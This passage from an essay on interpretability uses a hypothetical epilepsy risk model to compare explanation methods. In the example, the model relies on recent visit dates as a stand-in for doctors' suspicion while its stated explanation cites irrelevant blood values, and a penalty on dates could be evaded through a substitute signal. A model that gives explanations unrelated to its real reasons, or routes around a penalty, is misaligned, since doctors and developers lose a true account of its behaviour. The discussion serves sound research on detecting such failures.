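The epilepsy example shows how these remedies compare. Suppose the model gives a patient a 70% risk, and its explanation cites the white blood cell count and serotonin level. Changing those values does not affect the score, but changing the last visit from nine days ago to ninety lowers it to 20%. Suppose the training records also came from a hospital where doctors who suspected epilepsy asked patients to return within two weeks. The model has learned to treat a recent visit as a sign that a doctor suspected epilepsy, and it raises the risk score accordingly.

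A readable model would expose this, because "last visit within two weeks" would appear among its rules with a large number of points. The developers could delete that rule. Accuracy on the old records would fall, but the rule had helped only by reflecting doctors' existing suspicions of the diagnosis, so it was of little use to the next doctor. If most of the useful information is in free-text notes, though, a readable model may not be able to use it.

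Penalising the model for using appointment dates might only appear to work. If the notes also record that a doctor has ordered a brain-wave test, the model could infer the doctor's suspicion from that instead. Editing the date would no longer change the score, so the developers might consider the problem solved. They would have to look for such substitutes and test the model at a hospital that schedules visits differently.

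A self-explanation trained on similar edits to patients' records could show the doctor that the score is high mainly because the last visit was recent. This would be a great improvement because the doctor would find the reason absurd and stop relying on the score, although the model itself would be no better. If the training had used only planted hints about professors' opinions, there would be little reason to expect an accurate explanation of how dates affect the score.

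An autoencoder might describe the model's state as "neurology follow-up, recent visit, low serotonin, high seizure risk". The doctor could check the serotonin level against the record, but the description would not show which of these had raised the score. It could prompt a researcher to change the visit date and rerun the model, which would provide evidence of whether the date affected the score.

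Other remedies leave the score unexplained. The blood results could be accurately labeled as medical arguments rather than causes of the score, but the doctor would still not know whether to trust the 70%. Arguments for and against epilepsy would help with the diagnosis but would not explain the score either. The blood results could even pass predict-select-verify as a highlight, if the model happened to give the same answer from those results alone.

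Teaching doctors the model's concept, or coining a word for it, would be harmful here. Doctors could learn something from the concept if the model had found an unknown early sign of epilepsy. Instead, they would learn to suspect epilepsy in patients whom other doctors already suspected of having it, and to call those patients back sooner. The appointment dates would then look even more predictive in the next set of records.
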